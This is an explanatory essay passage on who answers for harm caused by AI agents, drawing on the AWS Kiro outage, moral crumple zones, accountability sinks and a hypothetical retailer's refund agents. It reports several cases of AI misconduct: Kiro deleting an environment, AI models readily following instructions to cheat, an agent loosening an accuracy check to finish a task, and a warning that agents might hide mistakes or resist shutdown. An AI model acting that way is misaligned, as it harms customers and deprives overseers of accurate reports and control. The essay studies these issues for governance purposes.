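The cloud-cost consultant Corey Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, argues that Amazon blamed its engineers to protect the reputation of its AI tools. Amazon sells Kiro, so it had a motive. It had also encouraged the behaviour it was now blaming. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders wanted 80% of the relevant staff to use Kiro every week and tracked adoption closely. The anonymous employees may also have had motives, such as resentment of that target.

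Quinn also doubts that Amazon has enough people to do the extra reviewing, since it cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. An anonymous Amazon engineer quoted in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) said that people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". That is one person's opinion, but it is consistent with a survey of 1,100 developers cited by TechTarget. Although 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. The company behind the survey sells code-checking software.

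### Moral crumple zones

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human protects the technology and the company responsible for it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes Elish's argument that the main causes lay in the interaction between the pilots and the automation, which no certification covered. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised, so only the pilots could be found at fault. Kiro's case is similar in that, by Amazon's account, it acted within its permissions, which left the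 engineer as the obvious person to blame.

Sometimes the person in the crumple zone has done something wrong. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona, while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and investigators criticised the company's safety culture. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She deserved some blame, but her carelessness does not explain why Uber relied so heavily on one person staying alert.

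*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that people who answer for an outcome need both room to make decisions and a reason to fear punishment, whereas people in a moral crumple zone have only the second. By that test, the AWS engineer deserves some blame if they knew how much the role allowed and chose to let Kiro work without a colleague's review. If someone else had configured the role and the engineer had no reason to suspect a problem, the engineer fits Elish's description of someone in a crumple zone. Amazon has not explained who set the permissions or who expected them to be narrower.

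Even on the second version, this would be a mild case. Amazon did not name the engineer, and no punishment became public. It also changed its review process in response, which suggests that it did not see the incident as only one person's mistake.

An organisation can also put its approvers in this position by how it designs their screens. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen listed six possible responses, but for some participants the software left only four, two or one available. In the last emergency, every response led to a crash. Until then, people with only one available response had made better decisions, because the software always left a correct one. But they felt less responsible for the crash, while people with two available responses felt about as responsible as those with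 six.

These were feelings about a simulation, and a person can be responsible without feeling responsible. But the finding suggests a supervisor needs a real alternative to approving a refund. If every rejection brings a complaint from the supervisor's manager, the "reject" button is what Faas and colleagues call a pseudo-choice.

The organisation keeps its legal duties even when a reviewer approves an agent's actions hastily. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* considers a lender whose reviewer approves 300 of an agent's proposals a day, including some that wrongly freeze customers' accounts. Under EU data-protection law, the lender remains accountable for the frozen accounts. The approvals are evidence that the lender designed its oversight badly.

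### Accountability sinks

Blame can also disappear. Dan Davies, a former bank analyst, describes in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) how organisations create "accountability sinks" by leaving decisions to a rule book or computer system, so that nobody has to answer for them. In one of his examples, airline staff at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport put 440 ground squirrels through a shredder in 1999 because the animals had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following a government order, and nobody involved was responsible for asking whether it made sense. An accountability sink also stops complaints from reaching anyone who could change the decision.

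The retailer could unintentionally leave a customer without a refund and with no one to hold responsible, even if everyone involved answers honestly. For example, the mediator blocks a refund, and the customer calls a supervisor, who cannot override the decision. The team running the mediator says it only enforces the policy. The finance department wrote that policy two years ago for a different kind of claim, and its author has since left.

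Fixed rules can protect against favouritism, because they stop a supervisor from making exceptions for friends. The retailer can keep this protection as long as someone else has the authority to reconsider a bad rule and the customer can reach that person.

The way people talk about agents can also hide who is responsible. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that rules which treat an agent as able to decide or understand shift accountability onto "a non-existent subject". The paper calls this a moral crumple zone, but Davies's term, "accountability sink", fits better because no person absorbs the blame. It proposes placing responsibility entirely on the people who configure the agent. Reports that Kiro "decided" to delete an environment may hide responsibility in this way, while Amazon's phrase "user error" may put all the blame on one engineer, and neither description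 identifies who gave the role its permissions.

The people who configure an agent should not bear all the responsibility for the harm it causes. The engineer who sets a refund agent's permissions, for example, may have had no say in the returns policy, the staffing of the review team or the launch date.

### How a mediator changes who gets blamed

In the AWS case, if Kiro had been given its own identity and narrower permissions than the engineer, a mediator could have held the deletion until a second engineer approved it. The record would also have distinguished Kiro's request from the engineer's own commands.

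But a mediator can create a moral crumple zone if it records only the last person involved. The entry for the £180 coat refund shows that a supervisor approved it after three minutes. If the refund turned out to be wrong, an investigator would see the supervisor's name but not how many cases were waiting, what the screen showed or who had decided how many reviewers to employ. Storing these details with each approval would show whether the supervisor had a fair chance to catch the mistake.

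The same record can help prevent an accountability sink if each rule has a current owner with the power to change it. When an employee leaves, the retailer should reassign their rules as carefully as it cancels their login. It should also record the outcome of complaints about each rule, so that the rule's owner cannot later claim not to have known about them.

### Vague goals and dishonest results

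So far the harm has come from mistakes, but people can also use an agent to get a dishonest result without asking for it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one US cent for each point they reported. An honest participant would earn about 35 cents, while someone who reported ten sixes would earn 60.

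In the first study, 597 participants either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine in one of three ways.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of sample reports to train the machine | About 50% |
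| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study with 801 people gave very similar results, although participants could choose whether to use the machine. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of cheating. People who turn a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine, so they can avoid admitting to themselves that they are cheating, which they could not do if they had to write a rule turning every two into a six.

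The 15% figure depends on a strict definition, because Köbis and colleagues counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. Some participants may not have known what a middle setting would do, but that uncertainty also makes a vague goal easy to excuse.

In a third study, 390 people wrote their instructions in ordinary language. They classified about a quarter of their own instructions as asking for some dishonesty, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. There was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked other humans. The danger therefore seems to come more from leaving the method unstated than from using AI itself.

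When the instructions called for full cheating, about half of the human agents refused, even though they were paid to comply, while the AI models overwhelmingly obeyed. These were older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective remedy was a strongly worded ban on the specific form of cheating, placed next to the user's request, but it usually did not stop all the cheating. The ban is also hard to use widely, because someone has to anticipate each kind of dishonesty.

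The retailer's equivalent of the dial is a manager telling the refund agents to cut costs by 10%. The agents might do this by catching duplicate claims or by rejecting valid ones. If they reject valid ones, the manager can truthfully tell an ombudsman that nobody told the agents to. The retailer should therefore treat a goal as a policy and record its author and version. The author should have to state which methods are acceptable and which are forbidden, and check a sample of refusals after the goal takes effect. A manager who skipped these steps could still be asked how they expected the agents to save the money.

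### Whether sanctions deter anyone

A human agent who receives a dishonest instruction has a job and a reputation to lose, but an AI agent does not. The ability to foresee harm does not replace that deterrent. In an example from DeBardeleben, an agent has to rescue a failed physics simulation and can get it to finish by loosening an accuracy check. The agent may predict that loosening the check will hide a problem and do so anyway, if the deployment's reward for finishing the task is strong enough.

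Developers could try to give agents something to lose. DeBardeleben warns that an agent with a strong interest in its own survival might hide its mistakes or resist shutdown, which would make it harder to hold anyone to account.

One reply is that when an autopilot or a medical device causes harm, the law holds the companies that make and use it responsible rather than punishing the device, which gives them a reason to make it safer. DeBardeleben partly accepts this but points out that liability usually comes after the harm. It can prevent an agent's next bad action only if fear of liability has already led the deployer to add limits, reviews and records.

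Whether it does so depends on how often harm leads to a penalty. Suppose 30 of the retailer's 60 daily errors are wrongful refusals, and the retailer pays £50 to each wrongly refused customer who complains. If one in ten complains, compensation costs about £55,000 a year. A control that halved the wrongful refusals would save only about £27,000 a year, so the retailer would have no financial reason to spend £100,000 a year on it. If the retailer had to compensate every customer it wrongly refused, the same control would save about £274,000. A regulator could narrow this gap by requiring the retailer to search its records for similar cases whenever a complaint reveals a fault.

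*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* favours strict liability, under which a company pays for harm whether or not it was careless. The distinction between "AI error" and "user error" would then not matter to an injured customer, but the company would still need to work out which of its own people should change what they do.

### Who can answer for what

A sensible way to allocate blame is to hold each person accountable for what they could have changed. In the table below, the user is the employee who gives the agent a task, not the customer.

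| Role | What they control | What they should explain | What they cannot fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who sets limits | Which tasks agents do, how much they can spend, how many reviewers there are | Why they accepted the risk and on what evidence | One reviewer's carelessness |
| Named owner | The agent's goal, instructions and continued use | Why the agent had this goal, and what they did about known errors | A limit they asked the executive to change |
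| Team running the mediator | Identities, enforcement of rules, records | Whether the mediator applied the current rule and recorded the result accurately | Whether the rule was wise |
| Approver | Decisions on escalated cases | Why they approved or rejected a case | Cases they had no time to read |
| User | The task and the information they supply | What they asked for and why | Permissions they could not see or change |
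| Supplier | The model or software and its updates | Known faults, changes and promised performance | Limits the retailer set badly |

If the table were applied to the AWS interruption, questions would go to whoever maintained the role's permissions and whoever allowed AI tools to work without a second approval. The engineer would answer for what they asked Kiro to do.

The supplier's row depends heavily on the contract. IMDA advises deployers to settle security, performance and data protection in their contracts, and to ask for features such as separate agent identities and logs of tool calls. If a supplier cannot provide them, IMDA suggests choosing another product or giving the agent less to do. Otherwise the retailer could have to answer for faults it cannot investigate.

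### PwC Singapore's allocation and a wrong refund

IMDA's framework describes how PwC Singapore, a professional-services firm, divides responsibility among four roles when it uses three agents to draft research and analysis for internal reports. The use case owner confirms that the task suits the agents and remains accountable for their responsible use and for human oversight. A technology-risk team advises on risks and controls. An in-house team called the AI Factory builds and monitors the system and manages changes to its models. Subject specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it.

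Suppose the retailer adopts this scheme, and then a model update makes its refund agent treat final-sale items as returnable. The agent proposes a £180 refund for a final-sale coat, and a supervisor approves it. The development team has to explain how it tested the update, the supervisor has to explain what they checked, and the owner has to show that the supervisor had enough time and information. Because the owner remains accountable for oversight, the retailer cannot end its investigation with the supervisor, who is therefore less likely to become a moral crumple zone.

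If the coat had cost £60, the agent would have paid the refund without asking anyone. PwC's specialists review every draft, but the retailer's supervisors see only 2% of the agents' actions. Nobody fills the fourth role for the other 98%, so the owner and the development team share responsibility for the result.

The scheme also leaves open who chose the £100 limit. PwC's risk team advises on controls, and the firm's wider governance framework may settle who makes the final decision. The retailer would need to name an executive responsible for the limit and keep a record of the advice. If the risk team had recommended £50, a regulator should be able to find out who rejected that figure and why.

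A customer whose valid claim the agent refused would fare worst, because none of the four roles includes answering to outsiders. That omission is reasonable for internal reports, where colleagues are usually the first to suffer from a bad draft. The retailer would need to add someone who can hear the complaint, read the record and pay the refund. That person should also be able to make the owner respond when the same complaint recurs.

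## Which decisions should be centralised, and which left to business units?

The person who hears a customer's complaint could work at head office or in the region where the customer bought the coat. An organisation faces the same choice for almost every part of central mediation, and it can choose differently for each.

| Function | If head office controls it | If the regions control it |
|---|---|---|
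| Identity | Head office issues every agent's credentials | Each region issues credentials to its own agents |
| Policy | One team writes the refund rules | Each region writes its own |
| Enforcement | Every request goes to one mediator | Software in each region checks requests against the rules |
| Approval | One team decides all escalated cases | Supervisors in each region decide their own |
| Records | One archive holds every entry | Each region keeps its own archive |

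Tallam's five-plane design, for example, centralises the decision on each action but not its enforcement. One component evaluates the whole request, including who delegated the task and what the agent has already done. The company's existing controls on its network, identities, devices and data enforce the decision, and their results go into a single record. If each control decided separately, the network control might have a message's destination but no record that the agent had just read a confidential file. Tallam, who works at the AI company Kamiwaza, has tested the core decision software but not the full design with working agents.

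The case for central control is strongest for identity and records. If a regulator asks how many agents the retailer runs, or an ombudsman wants every refusal under one rule, 20 regional lists will take longer to search and may not match. But head office need not issue the agents' credentials. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes credentials, signed by the responsible person, that state which agent may do what and when the permission expires. That person can revoke the permission sooner. A regional manager could set up an extra refund agent this way during the Christmas rush, as long as a copy of the credential went to the central registry.

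### Three ways to divide the work

The retailer could send every action through one gate at head office. It could instead write the rules centrally and let each region's software enforce them. Or it could let the regions write and enforce their own rules, with auditors checking the results.

| | One gate | Central rules, local enforcement | Self-governing regions under audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Checks are quick, but rule changes wait for head office | Rule changes still wait for head office | A region can change a rule the same day |
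| Local knowledge | Affects the rules only if someone reports it | The same, unless the rules leave some settings to the regions | Affects the rules directly |
| Consistency | Every region gets the same rule at once | The same, if every region has the current version | Similar customers may get different answers |
| Failure | A wrong rule or an outage affects everyone | A wrong rule affects everyone, but an outage can stay in one region | Most errors stay in one region, but may last until an audit |
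| Who can give an account | Head office, which may know little about the case | Head office for the rule, the region for how it applied it | The regional manager for the decision, head office for allowing the arrangement |

A mediator checks a request in milliseconds, but changing a rule can take much longer. If each of the 20 regions asks for two rule changes a month and head office can examine 25, the backlog grows by 15 a month. After six months it reaches 90, more than three months' work. Head office might then start approving changes without understanding them, so the regions would in practice decide the rules and head office would have only formal authority over them.

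Local enforcement avoids a single point of failure, but one region might still be applying last month's limit, much as one of Knight Capital's eight servers ran old code. Head office therefore needs regular confirmation of which version of the limits each region is using.

If a retailer lets each regional office set its own rules for AI agents, a manager who wrote a rule last week can probably explain it. But the customer's contract is with the retailer, and a court is unlikely to accept that a regional office made the decision on its own, unless that office is a separate company, so head office would have to answer for rules it had never read.

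### Hayek's argument for local decisions

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument for leaving decisions to people close to the facts in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Writing against central planning of whole economies, he argued that no single mind ever holds all the knowledge an economy depends on. Much of it is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half-empty. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a planner, because compiling them lumps together things that differ in ways that may matter to the decision.

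A shop manager in Leeds may know that the zips on one delivery of coats jam after a week. Head office can't easily tell from a rise in refunds whether the cause is a faulty zip or fraud. If the manager can tell the AI agents to accept claims on that delivery, customers get their money the same day. If she has to ask head office first, the agents may spend a fortnight asking customers for photographs, which don't show the fault.

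AI weakens Hayek's argument a little, because a model can read the messages from every shop and one mediator can apply thousands of different local rules, which no planner in 1945 could have done. But AI can use only what somebody has recorded. If the manager learned about the zips from customers at the till, no central system has that information until she enters it.

Hayek thought people on the spot need to know how their decisions affect everyone else, as well as knowing their local circumstances. In a market, they learn this from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and buyers use less of it, even if they don't know why it is scarce. The retailer's regions have no equivalent. A manager who loosens the refund rules pleases local customers, but the whole company pays the fine if an agent leaks their details. Head office could charge each region for its own overpayments and upheld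 complaints, but it would struggle to put a price on the risk of a leak.

Uniform rules have benefits besides preventing favouritism. Two people with the same coat and the same fault should get the same answer, whichever shop they used. A uniform rule is also easier to challenge, because one customer who proves it wrong can get it changed for everybody. And if refunds need 15 rules, auditors can test those far more thoroughly than the 300 that 20 regions might write.

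### Refunds in different shops and countries

A retailer that sells in several countries can legally use one refund rule everywhere only if it gives every customer the most generous terms that any of those countries requires. In the UK, customers usually have 30 days to reject faulty goods for a full refund. EU law makes sellers liable for faults for at least two years, though they can normally offer a repair or replacement first, and Spain has extended the period to three years.

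Differences in national consumer law are a weaker reason for local control than they seem. A lawyer in London can look up Spanish law, so head office can write a rule for each country. The jammed zips are much closer to the kind of local knowledge Hayek described.

The limit on what an agent can pay without approval is a better candidate for local control. A region that sells mostly expensive coats might account for 600 of the retailer's 1,200 escalations a day, while the other 19 regions average about 32 each. At three minutes a case, those 600 would take 30 hours to review. The region's manager might sensibly raise the limit from £100 to £200 because a £180 refund is ordinary there, but she might also raise it just to clear the queue. Head office could let regions choose any limit up to £200, provided they record a reason, and then compare error rates before and after each change. Customers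 would have the same right to a refund everywhere, and only the amount of checking would differ.

Some prohibitions should have no regional exceptions, such as the ban on sending a refund to a card that wasn't used for the purchase. Regional staff seldom know anything that would justify an exception, and fraudsters would soon find any region that made one.

Approval can also be split. Supervisors in the region know the stock, so they are well placed to decide escalated claims. A complaint about a refusal should go to someone outside the region, because a supervisor may be reluctant to overturn a rule that her manager wrote.

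### MSD's five levels of agency

MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, varies its central control according to what each agent can do. It uses agents for work such as producing clinical-trial protocols and reviewing documents. In a case study that IMDA published, MSD describes five levels of agency, based on factors such as an agent's permissions, the data it can use and how closely people oversee it.

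MSD gives agents at the lower levels a quick, light review. Those in the middle need an AI impact assessment. Agents at higher levels go to the team that reviews the company's overall technical architecture, with testing where appropriate. MSD considers monitoring insufficient for the highest levels, so it is building software at its AI gateway to enforce policy while agents run. It plans to have this in place before it enables those levels.

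MSD's rule confining suppliers' agents to their own platforms addresses a different risk. A supplier will have tested its agent on its own platform, but may not have tested how the agent acts on another company's system. The rule is somewhat inconvenient for MSD, because an agent in one product cannot finish a job in another without an exception.

The retailer could copy much of this. An agent that only drafts replies might need a ten-minute registration, while one that pays small refunds might need an impact assessment. An agent that could rewrite the refund rules for all 20 regions would have to wait until enforcement at the gateway was in place. Regions would then have a reason to understate what their agents can do, so head office should check each agent's level itself. It should check again whenever an agent gets a new tool, because a drafting agent with access to the payment system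 can do more than draft replies.

The case study is MSD's own account and gives no figures for errors, incidents or waiting times. The arrangement is plausible, but the case study doesn't show whether the heavier reviews catch anything that the light ones miss.

### Does a central coordinator reduce errors?

Experiments on teams of AI agents provide some numbers, although they concern a different kind of centre. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of organising agents, across 260 combinations of model, task and structure. The experiments used nine models from three companies and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. Every structure had the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

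| Structure | Tasks completed | Error amplification in the agents' working |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Several agents working separately, with their answers joined together | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Several agents debating as equals | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| A central coordinator that assigns and checks work | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| A coordinator, with some contact between the other agents | 45.2% | 5.1 |

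For the last column, Kim and colleagues used the text the agents generated to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. The figure of 17 for separate agents therefore does not mean that they made 17 times as many mistakes. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In financial analysis, a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because the agents could study company filings, news and operations separately before it combined their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, the rate fell from 56.8% to 28.2%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the ingredients and make the item in three steps, but the coordinator assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory, and neither job was necessary. Overall, teams with a coordinator took 27.7 turns per task,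 compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

The coordinator was an AI agent helping to do the work, whereas a mediator checks actions against policy. The experiment measured task accuracy, not accountability, so it cannot show whether anyone could have explained a wrong answer or faced consequences for it. It does suggest that agents' work needs some check before it is combined. That check need not come from the centre, because agents checking one another as equals completed about as many tasks as those with a coordinator.

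### When the other agent belongs to someone else

A head office can choose among these designs only for agents it controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes three situations. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, as sellers do in an online marketplace. In an open environment there are no common rules, and a careful deployer treats any unfamiliar agent as potentially hostile.

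Reid and colleagues count a division or even a team as an organisation if it has its own authority. A retailer with self-governing regions could therefore have some of the problems of a federation, such as incompatible records. It could also enter an open environment without deciding to, as soon as a customer sends an AI agent to claim a refund.

In one of their examples, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation with a seller's agent, the company realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The purchasing agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. If both agents worked for one company, head office could cancel the deal. Here the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process, and the seller may already have shipped the servers.

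The buyer could have prevented this by making its agent check the limit again just before agreeing. A cooling-off period would also have given someone time to notice. The signed credentials in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* would help only if the buyer revoked the old credential and the seller's agent checked for a revocation before closing the deal.

It is also harder to work out afterwards what happened, because each company logs only its own side. Reid and colleagues recommend shared identities and a shared log that reveals tampering. Each company would sign the entries for its own agents, committing itself to their accuracy. The companies must also agree on vocabulary, since a field labelled "authorised" may mean "within budget" to one and "approved by a manager" to another.

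In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind go further in rejecting centralisation. They argue that central registries of agents are unlikely to scale, and that a central coordinator can become a bottleneck and a single point of failure. They prefer markets in which agents bid for tasks. Their argument concerns agents across the whole web, most of which have never worked together, so it is no reason for a retailer with 200 agents to give up its registry.

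The proposal by Tomašev and colleagues for long chains of delegation is more useful to the retailer. Its refund agent might ask a courier's agent to collect the coat, and the courier's agent might pass the job to a local delivery firm's agent. The retailer has no contract with the delivery firm and cannot inspect its systems. Under the proposal, the courier monitors the delivery firm and signs a report on its work, while the retailer checks that the courier is competent to monitor. They suggest that a trusted third party certify the courier's monitoring, which seems wise because the courier has a motive to report favourably on a firm it chose.

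If the delivery firm loses the coat, the retailer claims against the courier, and the courier claims against the delivery firm. In a longer chain, a customer could have no idea whom to claim against. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. An agent has no money, so in practice a company would have to accept the liability. If the retailer accepted it, the retailer would refund the customer, whoever lost the coat.

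These are proposals for a kind of trade that has barely begun. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that few deliberately connected their agents to each other, even internally. Walmart already uses agents from a company called Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers still use human negotiators.

### Buying the agents and the mediator from one supplier

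A company can also lose control of its mediator to the mediator's supplier. Reid and colleagues note that software suppliers are building agents into everyday office products, so staff may get agents that nobody specifically chose to buy. Microsoft, for example, sells both tools for building agents and systems that identify and control them.

If the retailer buys both from one supplier, the parts should work together from the start, and there is only one company to call when something breaks.

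When an agent overpays customers, the supplier's mediator holds much of the evidence on whether the agent malfunctioned or the retailer set it up badly. The supplier would prefer to blame the setup. Amazon, which sells Kiro, blamed the interruption at AWS on misconfigured access. It may have been right, but a customer in a similar dispute would want evidence from another source, such as bank statements or copies of the records that the supplier cannot alter. The retailer could also insist on approving any update that changes how the mediator applies its limits.

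Leaving a supplier can also be difficult. Reid and colleagues warn that suppliers may adopt incompatible standards, that identity systems are especially prone to lock-in, and that no institution is clearly responsible for making different systems work together. After three years, a retailer that wanted to switch would have to issue new credentials to 200 agents and rewrite its rules in another format. It would also need a way to read roughly 66 million old refund records, because customers in England could still sue over many of those refunds.

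Using a different supplier for the mediator would make the evidence more independent, but each supplier could blame the other for a fault, and the retailer's engineers would have to maintain the connection between the two systems. A smaller retailer might reasonably decide to buy everything from one firm. It should at least require that firm to export rules and records in a format other products can read, and it should try moving one region's ten agents to a rival system before it renews the contract.
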